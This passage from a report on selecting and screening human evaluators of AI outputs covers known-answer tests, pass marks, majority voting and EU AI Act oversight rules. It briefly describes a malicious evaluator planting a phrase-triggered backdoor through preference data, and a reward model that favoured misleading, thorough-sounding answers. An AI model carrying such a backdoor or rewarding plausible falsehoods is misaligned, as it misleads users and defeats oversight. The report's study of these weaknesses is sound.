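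The gains probably don't come mainly from cognitive ability. Only 63 of the 239 workers who started in the testing condition received a task, and most of the others left after one round, which included two of the five tests. The workers who remained had therefore shown some persistence. The cut-off of 50% predicted accuracy is also low enough to remove mostly people who were clicking at random. The tasks were ordinary crowd work from before ChatGPT, so the experiment is better evidence that tests can filter out careless applicants than that they can identify the most able of the careful applicants.

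### A task that defeated nearly everyone

Evaluators sometimes read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, to see how it got there. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in that reasoning influenced later ones. They used reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 school arithmetic problems. To find the real influences, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Participants saw a later sentence and four earlier ones, and had to choose which of the four had influenced it.

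In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's reasoning includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but the model wrote much the same thing without that sentence.

Eighty people answered 50 such questions, with a bonus for the best performers. They were right 29% of the time on average, where guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) scored 28% and others 30%. Those with a master's degree scored 29%, against 28% for those with a bachelor's. Frequent use of AI, familiarity with reasoning texts and time spent on a question made no significant difference either. The groups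 were small enough that the study could have missed an advantage of a few points, but it would have detected a large one.

General skill was of little use because the answer depended on how a missing sentence would affect the model, which even a perfect understanding of the text doesn't reveal. Readers also seem to have been misled by a shared habit of looking for sentences connected in meaning, as they would in a person's argument, and a better reader would probably do this more consistently. Participants scored 21% on Qwen-3's reasoning, which is worse than guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

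The formula for the gain from selection shows why recruiting better people wouldn't help with a task like this. If people don't differ in their real ability at the task, no test can identify people who will do it better. Their scores will still vary by luck. On Qwen-3's questions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and the actual figure was 7.3, so there is no sign that anyone was better at these questions than anyone else.

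On DeepSeek-R1's questions, by contrast, people averaged 38%, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10 points, assuming about 25 questions per model. Some people therefore seem to have been noticeably better than others at following DeepSeek-R1, although Levy and colleagues call the failure universal. None of the traits in the study explains the difference.

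The result applies to evaluators who have to work out how a model reached its answer, and much less to those who only check the answer. The experiment did not test whether participants could tell if the models' answers were correct, and nearly any adult could confirm that James runs 540 metres a week.

### Restriction of range

All 80 participants spoke English as their first language, had an approval rating of 99% or more on the recruitment platform and had at least a bachelor's degree, so the study could compare graduates only with other graduates. A trait that matters a great deal in the whole population may predict little in a group whose members hardly differ in it, a problem statisticians call restriction of range. For example, height matters in basketball, but it is a poor guide to who is best among professionals because nearly all of them are tall.

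The size of the effect depends on how much selection narrows the spread of scores:

correlation among the selected = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation in the whole population, and u is the standard deviation of test scores among the selected people divided by that among everyone. If numeracy scores in the Survey of Adult Skills follow a bell curve, their standard deviation falls from 58 points among all adults to about 25 among those at Level 4 or above, so u is about 0.43. A population correlation of 0.50 would then shrink to 0.24 among these adults, and one of 0.30 would shrink to 0.13. In a study of 80 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.22 to be statistically significant, so a study of 80 highly numerate people would probably not detect the weaker correlation.

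Restriction of range may therefore have hidden a link with education in the study of reasoning texts. But it cannot explain the average of 29%, because graduates should do better than the general population on any task where general skill helps.

Recruiters can misread their own data for the same reason. If a developer hires only people with high numeracy scores, the test may still be useful even if the scores barely predict which of them judge well, because the comparison leaves out everyone the test rejected. A test can look more useful in an open crowdsourcing pool than it would among serious applicants, because the pool includes people who make no effort.

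### What expertise and familiarity add

People who know AI text well can be very good at recognising it. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), Wang, Xing and colleagues recruited 19 native speakers of nine languages, all researchers or practitioners who worked with language models. Their average accuracy was 87.6%, far above the 57% in Chein and colleagues' study, but the tasks also differed. Most of the experts' tasks showed a human text and an AI text side by side, and Chein and colleagues' participants also did better, at 78%, when they could compare two comments. Wang and colleagues tested no lay readers, so their results can't separate the effect of expertise from that of an easier task.

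Their results also show restriction of range. Five experts who judged the same Chinese answers all scored 99% or 100%, which leaves almost no variation in scores for differences in ability to explain. Expertise did not help with every kind of text. Accuracy was 93% to 100% on Arabic news, but 50% on short Arabic tweets and 51% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, no better than guessing.

Working closely with AI text seems to help people judge it, and using technology a lot is evidently a poor substitute. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that people who often used AI for writing excelled at detecting AI-generated articles without any training. The majority verdict of five such people was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles. In Chein and colleagues' study, by contrast, people who spent more time on smartphones and social media mistook AI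 texts for human ones more often.

Credentials only sometimes predicted skill at recognising AI writing in the earlier studies that Chein and colleagues review. Art majors were no better than other students at recognising AI poetry, and college faculty were no better than their students at detecting AI writing samples. High school teachers identified the AI essay in a pair 70% of the time and their students 62%, but people who considered themselves experts in the subject did no better than the rest. Doctoral students in computer science were much better at spotting AI-written science abstracts than AI-written encyclopedia articles, probably because they knew how real abstracts read.

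Judging AI output can also depend on an ability that neither a degree nor a literacy test measures. Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, found that a general skill at recognizing objects predicts who can spot artificial faces. Gauthier said in SciTechDaily's *Forget IQ* that the team was shocked that neither intelligence nor technology training helped.

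Practice with feedback may be an alternative to selecting people by test scores or credentials. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports an experiment in which 255 Czech speakers chose the human-written text from each of a series of pairs, to test whether immediate feedback improved their judgement. It concludes that people can learn to tell the texts apart, or at least learn to recognise when they can't.

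### Judging well on average and catching rare errors

Most of these studies measure average accuracy, which can be a poor predictor of who will catch a serious mistake. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 40 are wrong. One evaluator approves everything, and another catches 32 of the 40 errors but also rejects 48 correct outputs.

| | Approves everything | Checks carefully |
|---|---|---|
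| Correct verdicts | 960 | 944 |
| Judging accuracy | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 40 | 8 |
| False approval rate | 100% | 20% |

In this example, which uses invented figures, the evaluator who checks nothing has the higher judging accuracy of the two. As models make fewer errors, average accuracy depends more on approving correct outputs, so a trait that predicts it may be unrelated to catching errors.

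Shaw and Nave avoid this problem by scoring people separately on the questions the chatbot got right and the questions it got wrong. If their chatbot had been right 96% of the time, people with access to it would have averaged about 69%, well above the 46% people scored alone, but they would still have done worse than people without it on the questions it got wrong. The experiments still provide little evidence about rare errors, because the chatbot was wrong often enough for participants to notice. Someone who has just approved 200 good outputs in a row may be less alert than someone who has recently seen a bad one.

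Recruiting evaluators who agree with their colleagues could make evaluation worse. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessing AI answers sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, and let factual errors pass as a result. One evaluator, who frequently identified biases and inconsistencies, kept diverging from the others and would therefore rank among the weaker evaluators on a measure of agreement.

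### What a recruiter can infer

A high score on a general test slightly improves the odds that someone will judge well. If the correlation is 0.30 and scores follow a bell curve, a person one standard deviation above average on the test would judge better than an average scorer about 59% of the time. Under the same assumptions, nearly 30% of the top tenth of judges would come from the lower half of test scorers, so a strict cut-off would turn away many good evaluators. A low score is more informative when the task plainly requires the skill, as the disease calculation requires numeracy.

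A degree is useful evidence when it is in the field of the task. On the GPQA science questions, specialists did far better than highly skilled people from other fields. Outside that field, a degree is at most a rough sign of general skill, which a short test measures more directly. In the study of reasoning texts, requiring a master's instead of a bachelor's would have gained almost nothing.

Test scores and degrees are not a sound basis for predicting how often someone will miss a serious error, or whether anyone can do the task at all. To find out, a recruiter has to test a varied group of people on AI outputs already known to be right or wrong, include plenty of wrong ones, and record false approvals separately from other mistakes. If the group's results are near chance and vary no more than luck would produce, stricter hiring will not help, and the recruiter should change the task or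 the information evaluators receive.

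## Screening and qualifying candidates

A recruiter can test candidates on known-answer items (outputs whose correct verdicts are already known) and hire whoever reaches a set pass mark. But if few applicants have the skill, even an accurate test will pass more unqualified people than qualified ones. Some candidates will also pass with help from a chatbot.

### Building a test from the real task

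Known-answer items should use the same kinds of question, the same model's answers and the same instructions as the job. To make items for people who will check summaries, a recruiter could start from a correct summary of the two newspaper articles about the bus lane. Changing the council's figure of four minutes to fourteen produces an item with a factual error. Deleting the objection that the council measured journeys in the school holidays produces an omission, the kind of error people tend to miss most often. The recruiter should also keep some correct summaries, including a clumsily written one, to catch candidates who reject whatever reads badly.

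Planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own mistakes, so the test should include real ones that experts have found in its output. About half of the items should be wrong, because a test with only a few wrong outputs gives little evidence of how often a candidate approves them. But candidates soon learn to expect errors and look harder than they would at work, where perhaps one output in 25 is wrong.

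Difficulty should vary too, but items that nearly all candidates get right, or nearly all get wrong, do not help to separate them. Trying the items out on a few people of known ability will identify these, and can also expose mistakes in the answer key if strong evaluators keep disagreeing with it. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), a study of videos that present research papers, compared a language model's answers to the screening questions with co-authors' judgements and settled any differences by discussion.

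### Pass marks and test length

The pass mark depends on how many errors the developer can accept. Suppose a model gets 4% of its outputs wrong, one evaluator checks each output, and the developer wants at most 1 output in 200 to be both wrong and approved. The evaluator can then approve at most 12.5% of the wrong outputs, because 12.5% of 4% is 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

A test score is only an estimate of someone's ability, and on a short test luck affects it a great deal. A standard formula gives the number of items needed to tell a stronger evaluator from a weaker one:

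number of items = ((1.645 × √(w(1 − w)) + 1.282 × √(s(1 − s))) / (s − w))²

Here s is the stronger evaluator's accuracy and w is the weaker one's. The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 come from the bell curve and correspond to a 5% chance of passing the weaker evaluator and a 10% chance of failing the stronger one. For accuracies of 90% and 75%, the formula gives (0.712 + 0.385) / 0.15, or about 7.31, which squared is 53.5, so the test needs about 54 items. With 46 correct answers needed to pass, the exact risks are 5.3% and 8.6%.

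| Weaker evaluator's accuracy | Items needed to tell them from a 90%-accurate evaluator |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 16 |
| 75% | about 54 |
| 80% | about 109 |
| 85% | about 378 |

A recruiter can therefore weed out poor evaluators quickly, but can't realistically separate good ones from slightly better ones before hiring them.

These lengths apply to overall accuracy. False approvals can be measured only on wrong outputs, and it takes 54 of those to tell someone who approves 10% of them from someone who approves 25%. If half of the items are correct, the test needs 108 items, which would take 18 hours at ten minutes each. Ending the test once a candidate has failed saves some of this time. On the 54-item test, a candidate fails at the ninth mistake, which someone guessing between two outputs will make after about 18 items on average.

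In the study of research videos, candidates had to answer at least seven of ten background questions correctly before they could judge videos about a paper, and 24 of 35 were eligible. Ten questions can exclude people who don't know the subject, but someone who would answer 75% of such questions correctly on average still has a 78% chance of passing.

*D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, used 50 items with known answers. Candidates needed a Cohen's kappa above 0.75 against the answer key. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

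kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two equally common verdicts, a kappa of 0.75 would mean 87.5% agreement, so a candidate would need to match the key on at least 44 of the 50 items. This cutoff would pass 2% of candidates who are 75% accurate and fail 23% of those who are 90% accurate, which is reasonable if hiring a weak evaluator does more harm than losing a good one.

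Mistakes in the answer key also hurt good candidates. If 5% of the key's verdicts are wrong, a 90%-accurate evaluator will match the key on about 86% of items. On the 54-item test, this raises the evaluator's chance of failing from about 9% to about 34%.

### When few applicants have the skill

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 2% of them are qualified. The test passes 90% of qualified applicants and 5% of the rest. These are roughly the pass rates the 54-item test would have if qualified applicants were 90% accurate and the rest were 75% accurate. Those who pass then take a second test with the same pass rates.

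| Stage | Qualified | Unqualified | Share qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Passed one test | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Passed both tests | 162 | about 25 | 87% |

Nearly three-quarters of those who pass the first test are unqualified, because so many unqualified people applied. The second test removes most of them but also rejects another 18 qualified applicants.

Qualified people are 18 times as likely to pass a test as unqualified people (90% versus 5%), so each test multiplies by 18 the ratio of qualified to unqualified people among those who pass. A ratio of 1 to 49 becomes 18 to 49 after one test and 324 to 49 after two. If applicants were a random sample of adults in the countries surveyed, 13.9% would have Level 4 numeracy, and 74% of those who passed one test for it would be qualified. For the strict standard that only about 0.2% of adults meet, 3.5% of those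 who passed one test would be qualified, 39% of those who passed two and 92% of those who passed three.

Real applicants are not a random sample, but a recruiter can estimate how many are qualified from how many pass:

share of applicants qualified = (share who pass − 5%) / 85%

In the example, 670 of 10,000 applicants pass, or 6.7%, which gives back the original 2%. The estimate is very sensitive to the assumption that 5% of unqualified people pass. If 6% of them pass, the same result would mean that fewer than 1% of applicants are qualified.

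The 87% figure holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests contain the same kinds of item, people who passed the first by luck or a narrow talent may pass the second the same way. If half of the 490 unqualified people passed again, only 40% of the final group would be qualified. A second test should therefore use new items and different types of error, and perhaps require candidates to explain their verdicts.

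The arithmetic also overstates the problem because it only sorts people into qualified and unqualified. Many of the unqualified people who pass will be just short of the standard and would do little harm.

Two rounds of testing would take about 576,000 judgements, or roughly 3,600 for each qualified person found. At a dollar per judgement, the bottom of Lambert's price range, finding each qualified person would cost about $3,600. Advertising where more people have the skill is usually cheaper. If 20% of applicants were qualified instead of 2%, 82% of those who passed a single test would be qualified.

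### Working conditions and retests

Candidates may behave differently in a test than at work. Krishna, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction*, note that crowdsourcing platforms punish errors harshly, for example by withholding pay, so workers examine even simple items slowly and carefully. The researchers instead told workers to expect mistakes and showed them a new image every tenth of a second. Individual accuracy fell, but the combined answers of five workers were as precise as those of three workers who took 1.7 seconds per image. People can't check contracts at that speed, but the experiment illustrates how much pace and incentives affect individual accuracy.

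Candidates who will later be paid by the item also have more reason to avoid errors on a hiring test than on the job, so the test will tend to overstate their accuracy. The best protection is to make the test resemble the job, including its time limits and pay. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level tasks, gave candidates an exam in their field and then a trial under the same instructions as the full project. For *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), the recruitment company Mercor paid promising candidates to spend one to two hours writing questions and scoring criteria, the same work it was hiring them to do.

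Even a realistic test can't show how well someone will judge model outputs late in a long shift. Casper and colleagues list declining attention among the causes of evaluators' mistakes, and say the work can be mentally and sometimes emotionally demanding. A developer can watch for lapses in attention by mixing items with known answers into ordinary work without marking them.

It takes a while to learn much about one person this way. Someone who judges 48 items a day, one in 20 of which has a known answer, needs more than four weeks to complete 54 known-answer items. A team of 100 would complete 240 of these a day, so a developer could find out within a week or two whether the team's accuracy drops towards the end of shifts.

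Repeated tests also produce false alarms. An evaluator who stays 90% accurate and takes the 54-item test every month has about a 66% chance of failing at least once in a year, so one failure should lead to a retest rather than dismissal.

*Auto-Features* (2026), a project to identify car features in adverts, used a language model to check evaluators after they had done the work. The model redid 5,440 records, and researchers compared each of 44 evaluator accounts with the model and, where possible, with other people. They had decided in advance to flag only accounts that did poorly on both comparisons. This rule flagged no accounts, because few records had a second human verdict. The researchers then removed two accounts based only on their poor agreement with the model, which for one account was measured on just six records.

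Their decision was defensible because they checked all 30 affected records by hand and found that both accounts had misread the task, for example by linking the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel. Without that check, the decision would have been risky, because an evaluator who catches the model's mistakes will also disagree with the model.

Known-answer items do not protect against deliberate sabotage. Casper and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could plant a hidden behaviour in the model by preferring harmful outputs whenever a certain phrase appears. Such a person could judge every other item correctly.

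### What developers report about their screening

OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite approaches to screening in 2022. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company chose contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and researchers compared the results with their own. The researchers also scored candidates' written replies to delicate prompts on a scale of 1 to 7 and asked which topics and cultural groups the candidates felt able to judge. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, but made the final choice subjectively.

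Anthropic selected crowdworkers by reviewing their conversations with the AI, without filtering them by how often they agreed with its researchers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that the researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge the AI's replies well. Writing was easier to check, so they reviewed the conversations of about 20 workers who had produced some 80% of the data, and chose which of them to keep working with. When the researchers later compared the crowdworkers' choices with their own, the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

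The resulting reward model nevertheless picked the better reply in 86% of comparisons in a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on which another research group had reported a human average of 75%. Many of the workers' errors had probably cancelled out. But in the three comparisons where the reward model was confidently wrong, it scored a thorough-sounding, misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. The workers had not been expected to check facts closely, and they often preferred replies with dead web links. A few known-answer items of this kind could have revealed the weakness before training.

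Recent projects often recruit specialists and describe more formal hiring. Examples include OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on professional work; *Beyond Prompts* (2026), which studies machine translation; and *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which had people grade documents.

| Project | Background | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | At least 4 years in the occupation; 14 on average | Video interview, background check, training and quiz |
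| *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* | Extensive professional experience | Interview of 30–45 minutes, then a paid work test |
| *Xpertbench* | At least 3 years' practical experience | Exam in the field, then a trial of the real task |
| *D2VBench* | Master's degree | Theory test with a pass mark of 85 out of 100, then 50 known-answer items |
| *Beyond Prompts* (experts) | Professional translators | Editing test that included fact-checking, then an interview |
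| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* | Bachelor's degree in the subject | Possible exclusion for failed attention checks or low agreement with others |

Not all of these people were hired to judge outputs. GDPval's experts, for example, wrote tasks, and APEX's work test measured writing. Writing a good question is some evidence that a person can judge the answer, but it doesn't replace a test of judging.

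*Beyond Prompts* also used a second group of evaluators, selected with a standard English test but not the editing test. A language test can show that people understand both texts, but not whether they will notice that a fluent translation has changed a fact.

Some developers leave the vetting to suppliers. The companies that supplied the experts for *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) also selected them, and the experts had about ten years' experience on average. A developer who does this should ask for candidates' CVs and also their scores on items with known answers, including their false approval rates.

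### Passing without the skill

Candidates can use a chatbot to answer the test. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge workers increasingly outsource their work to chatbots, which defeats the purpose of human oversight. In the study of research videos, candidates had to acknowledge an instruction to rely on their own knowledge, but that works only with honest people.

A minority of cheats can ruin a screening process when qualified applicants are rare. Suppose one in ten of the 9,800 unqualified applicants uses an AI model that always passes. After the first test, 11% of those left are qualified, compared with 27% if nobody cheated. A second test raises the share only to 14%, compared with 87% without cheating, because the same 980 people pass again.

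The obvious way to keep candidates from copying a model's verdicts is to supervise the test. The recruiter can also include items that current models misjudge. On the 54-item test, nine such items would be enough to fail anyone who copied a model's verdicts, provided their model made the same mistakes. The recruiter would have to replace these items as models improved. These items also matter most for oversight, because an evaluator who repeats a model's verdict adds nothing to it.

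Leaked items have a similar effect. A candidate who is 75% accurate normally has a 5% chance of passing, but this rises to 79% if they have memorised the answers to half of the 54 items. Recruiters can draw each test at random from a large pool, retire old items and look for candidates who do much better on old items than on new ones.

Credentials can also let unqualified people through if they replace the test. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional knowledge, generally required its chemists and physicists to have a doctorate from one of the world's top 100 universities. Its consultants generally needed two years at one of seven named firms or four years elsewhere. Such rules can raise the share of qualified applicants, especially when the degree is in the field of the task. But if the share rises to 20% and the recruiter hires on credentials alone, four in five hires will still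 be unqualified. Requiring a famous university or employer also excludes capable people who studied or worked elsewhere.

### Rewarding agreement with the recruiter

When recruiters write the key to a known-answer test from their own opinions, candidates who share their blind spots score higher than candidates who notice them. Casper and colleagues see a clear selection effect in OpenAI's practice of screening evaluators for agreement with its researchers. They mention it while discussing evidence that ChatGPT became more politically biased after training on human feedback, though they say the exact cause of the bias is unclear.

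The evaluator's role determines whether testing candidates against the designers' own verdicts is a fault. According to Coyne, such tests suit evaluators who extend the designers' judgement, and high agreement is a reasonable goal for factual questions but not for evaluators who represent the public.

*PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, shows how the roles can overlap. All 39 of its legal experts had passed China's national legal examination. The researchers made 17 of them senior evaluators because their work best matched the project's requirements and "logical frameworks". Choosing evaluators this way should make the dataset consistent, but a lawyer with a sound objection to the framework would have been less likely to be promoted.

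Training can produce agreement too. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgements, 70 full-time workers labelled pairs of questions and answers. Inspected batches needed 90% agreement to pass. Agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months, while the research team discussed workers' questions almost daily. The researchers traced the early disagreements to their own overly simple criteria, so dismissing the workers who disagreed would have been a mistake. However, some disputes were about how an AI should discuss gun control and marijuana. On topics like these, higher agreement may only mean that workers have learned the researchers' position.

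Recruiters can reduce the problem by basing the answer key on independent evidence, such as a calculation or a source document, and by letting candidates challenge it. They can also separate the people who select evaluators from the people who want a particular result. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, a separate team handled recruitment and quality control behind an information barrier, and could exclude people only for reasons unrelated to the two measures under comparison. The team excluded one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews would have changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. Publishing such a comparison lets readers see whether exclusions affected the findings.

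### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, according to the Commission's *AI Act* page.

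Screening can address only part of this, because someone who recognises that the software has wrongly rejected a job applicant also needs permission to reverse the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system's provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output.

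These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

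Neither article sets a measurable standard of competence, such as a minimum accuracy, a test or a qualification. The closest requirement is that at least two competent people separately confirm any match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a distance, before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The 2026 regulation also changed the Act's general duty on AI literacy, so employers must now support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level.

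Technical standards or official guidelines could eventually be more precise. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, and are still developing the rest. The Commission must also issue guidelines that cover Articles 14 and 26. For now, employers must decide for themselves what counts as competent, and results from a known-answer test would give them some evidence.

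The articles cover people who oversee high-risk systems in use. They set no requirements for the evaluators whose judgements developers use to train a model.

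## How many evaluators each item needs, and when to use experts

Developers rarely find as many strong evaluators as they want through screening, so they often give the same item to several people and take the majority verdict. Enough moderately skilled people can match one very good evaluator if they make different mistakes, but adding people who make the same mistakes raises the cost and improves accuracy very little.

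### When a majority beats its members

Suppose 11 evaluators judge independently, and each picks the correct one of two outputs 60% of the time. The majority will be right about 75% of the time. If each evaluator is right only 45% of the time, perhaps because the wrong output is better written, the majority will be right about 37% of the time.

The jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, explains both results. It assumes that voters err independently and all have the same chance of being right. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% if that chance is above one half, and falls towards zero if it is below. This is because the share of correct votes in a large group settles close to each member's accuracy, so the majority is right even if that accuracy is only slightly above 50%.

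| Each evaluator's accuracy | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 25 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 37% | 31% | 16% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 98% |
| 70% | 78% | 92% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A majority vote of nine independent evaluators who are each right 70% of the time is about as accurate as one evaluator who is right 90% of the time. If each is right only 60% of the time, reaching that accuracy takes about 40 evaluators, and the number rises steeply as individual accuracy nears chance.

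Recruiters can make up for lower skill by collecting more judgements per item. By the know-or-guess estimate, someone who scores 300 in literacy picks the right output in a Level 4 task 63% of the time, and someone who scores 350 does so 81% of the time. A majority of 11 people who score 300 would be right 82% of the time if their guesses were independent. If scores follow a bell curve, 23% of adults score above 300 and 5% above 350, so a recruiter who can collect 11 judgements per item can recruit from a pool more than four times as large.

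When three evaluators decide by majority, the third matters only if the first two disagree. Two evaluators who are each 90% accurate disagree on 18% of items, so asking the third only then gives the same verdicts with an average of 2.18 judgements per item instead of 3.

The best rule for combining evaluators' votes also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose three evaluators check 1,000 outputs, of which 40 are wrong, and each independently approves 20% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones. A majority vote approves about 4 wrong outputs and rejects about 27 correct ones. Requiring all three to approve reduces the wrong outputs approved to less than one on average, but rejects about 260 correct ones. Requiring unanimous approval could therefore be sensible when checking drug doses but wasteful when checking restaurant tips.

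### Errors that evaluators share

Evaluators tend to get the same items wrong. Suppose they are right 90% of the time on most items but only 10% of the time on the 5% of items that contain a trap, such as a fluent summary that presents a disputed figure as a fact. Their average accuracy is 86%. A majority of 11 would be right 95% of the time, because it would get nearly every trap item wrong, and a majority of a thousand would do no better. If the evaluators had the same average accuracy but their errors were independent, a majority of 11 would be right 99.8% of the time.

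A standard formula estimates how many independent people such a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of evaluators and r is the average correlation between two evaluators' errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which shrinks more slowly as n grows when errors are correlated. In the trap example r is about 0.25, so 11 evaluators count as 3.1 independent evaluators. A majority vote of three independent evaluators, each 86% accurate, would also be right about 95% of the time.

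Eleven people whose errors correlate at 0.3 count as 2.75 independent people. As the group grows, this effective number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so at 0.3 it can't exceed about 3.3. The limit is ten at a correlation of 0.1 and two at 0.5. The effective number is only a guide to a majority's accuracy, which also depends on how the errors cluster.

A developer can estimate r by giving all its evaluators the same items with known answers. It then marks each verdict 1 if wrong and 0 if right, correlates the marks for each pair of evaluators, and averages the correlations. This doesn't work if each evaluator sees different items.

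Researchers have measured these correlations mostly in AI judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 judges and found an average error correlation of 0.36, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families. The panel still beat each individual judge, so correlated votes can help. Adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

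### Fifteen practitioners and the A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and records which does better. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked 15 people with at least two years' experience running such tests to predict the winners of 50 real tests from images of the pages. The original page had won half of the tests and the changed page the other half.

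The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests. Their confident predictions were right only 49.3% of the time. They agreed with one another well beyond chance, with a kappa of 0.53. If they chose each version about equally often, two of them would have picked the same version in roughly 77% of tests. The 15 practitioners were equivalent to about 1.8 independent people by the effective-number formula.

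Even if the practitioners had judged independently, their majority vote would have been no better than chance, because each of them was guessing at chance. The pages apparently didn't contain enough information to predict the winner, so the practitioners relied on the same professional folklore. A manager who saw only their agreement and experience would probably have trusted them.

With only 50 tests, the study can't rule out a true accuracy as high as about 58%. Dooskin also works for a company that sells AI predictions of A/B tests, so he has an interest in showing that people predict them badly. However, the paper grades the result as exploratory and reports many failures of the company's own product. The paper also cites an earlier survey in which more than 200 practitioners predicted eight real tests, with a prize for getting six right. They got 2.3 right on average, and nobody won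 the prize.

### How many people a panel of 32 AI judges equals

A developer short of human evaluators might use many AI judges instead. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on three sets of 1,000 questions about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had already answered each question. The researchers compared how the models' votes split with how the people's answers split. They calculated that the 32 models together matched the human split as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would have on the three sets, respectively.

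The count depends on what the panel is for. When verdicts were scored only as right or wrong, the 32 judges were worth about two independent votes. Based on how varied their errors were, they were worth 4.2 to 6.5 people, but varied errors do not necessarily cancel out. These figures don't mean that three or four people would be more accurate than the panel, because a panel can be accurate and still misrepresent how people's opinions divide. On the main measure, the researchers projected that doubling the panel to 64 would add the equivalent of only about a tenth of a person.

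Changing the panel's members helped more. In panels of five or seven, replacing at most two of the most accurate models with weaker but less similar ones raised the diversity measure by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Some of this gain may be luck, because the search chose replacements by their results on the same items used to measure the gain. If people behave similarly, a recruiter with ten evaluators from one training programme should prefer a slightly weaker eleventh from elsewhere to a stronger one from the same programme.

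### Giving better evaluators more weight

A majority vote treats a careful evaluator and a careless one alike. Suppose one evaluator is 90% accurate and two others are 60% accurate, all with independent errors. Their majority is right 79% of the time, which is worse than following the best evaluator alone. The ideal weight for a vote between two options is:

weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

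The best evaluator gets a weight of 2.20 and the other two get 0.41 each, so the best evaluator's judgment decides the result even when both others disagree with it.

Developers seldom know these accuracies. A method published by Dawid and Skene in 1979 estimates them without an answer key. It starts from something like the majority verdicts, estimates how often each evaluator disagrees with them, and recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to evaluators who seem reliable. It repeats these last two steps until the results stop changing much. The method estimates a separate error rate for each type of answer, so it can allow for an evaluator who approves nearly everything.

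The method needs several verdicts on each item. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, describe a successor that can work with one. It trains a language model on the evaluators' verdicts and estimates each person's reliability at the same time:

chance that an evaluator gives a verdict = b × the model's probability for that verdict + (1 − b) / K

K is the number of possible verdicts, and b is the evaluator's reliability, from 0 for pure guessing to 1. If an evaluator's verdicts don't fit the pattern the model is learning from everyone, b falls and that evaluator influences the training less.

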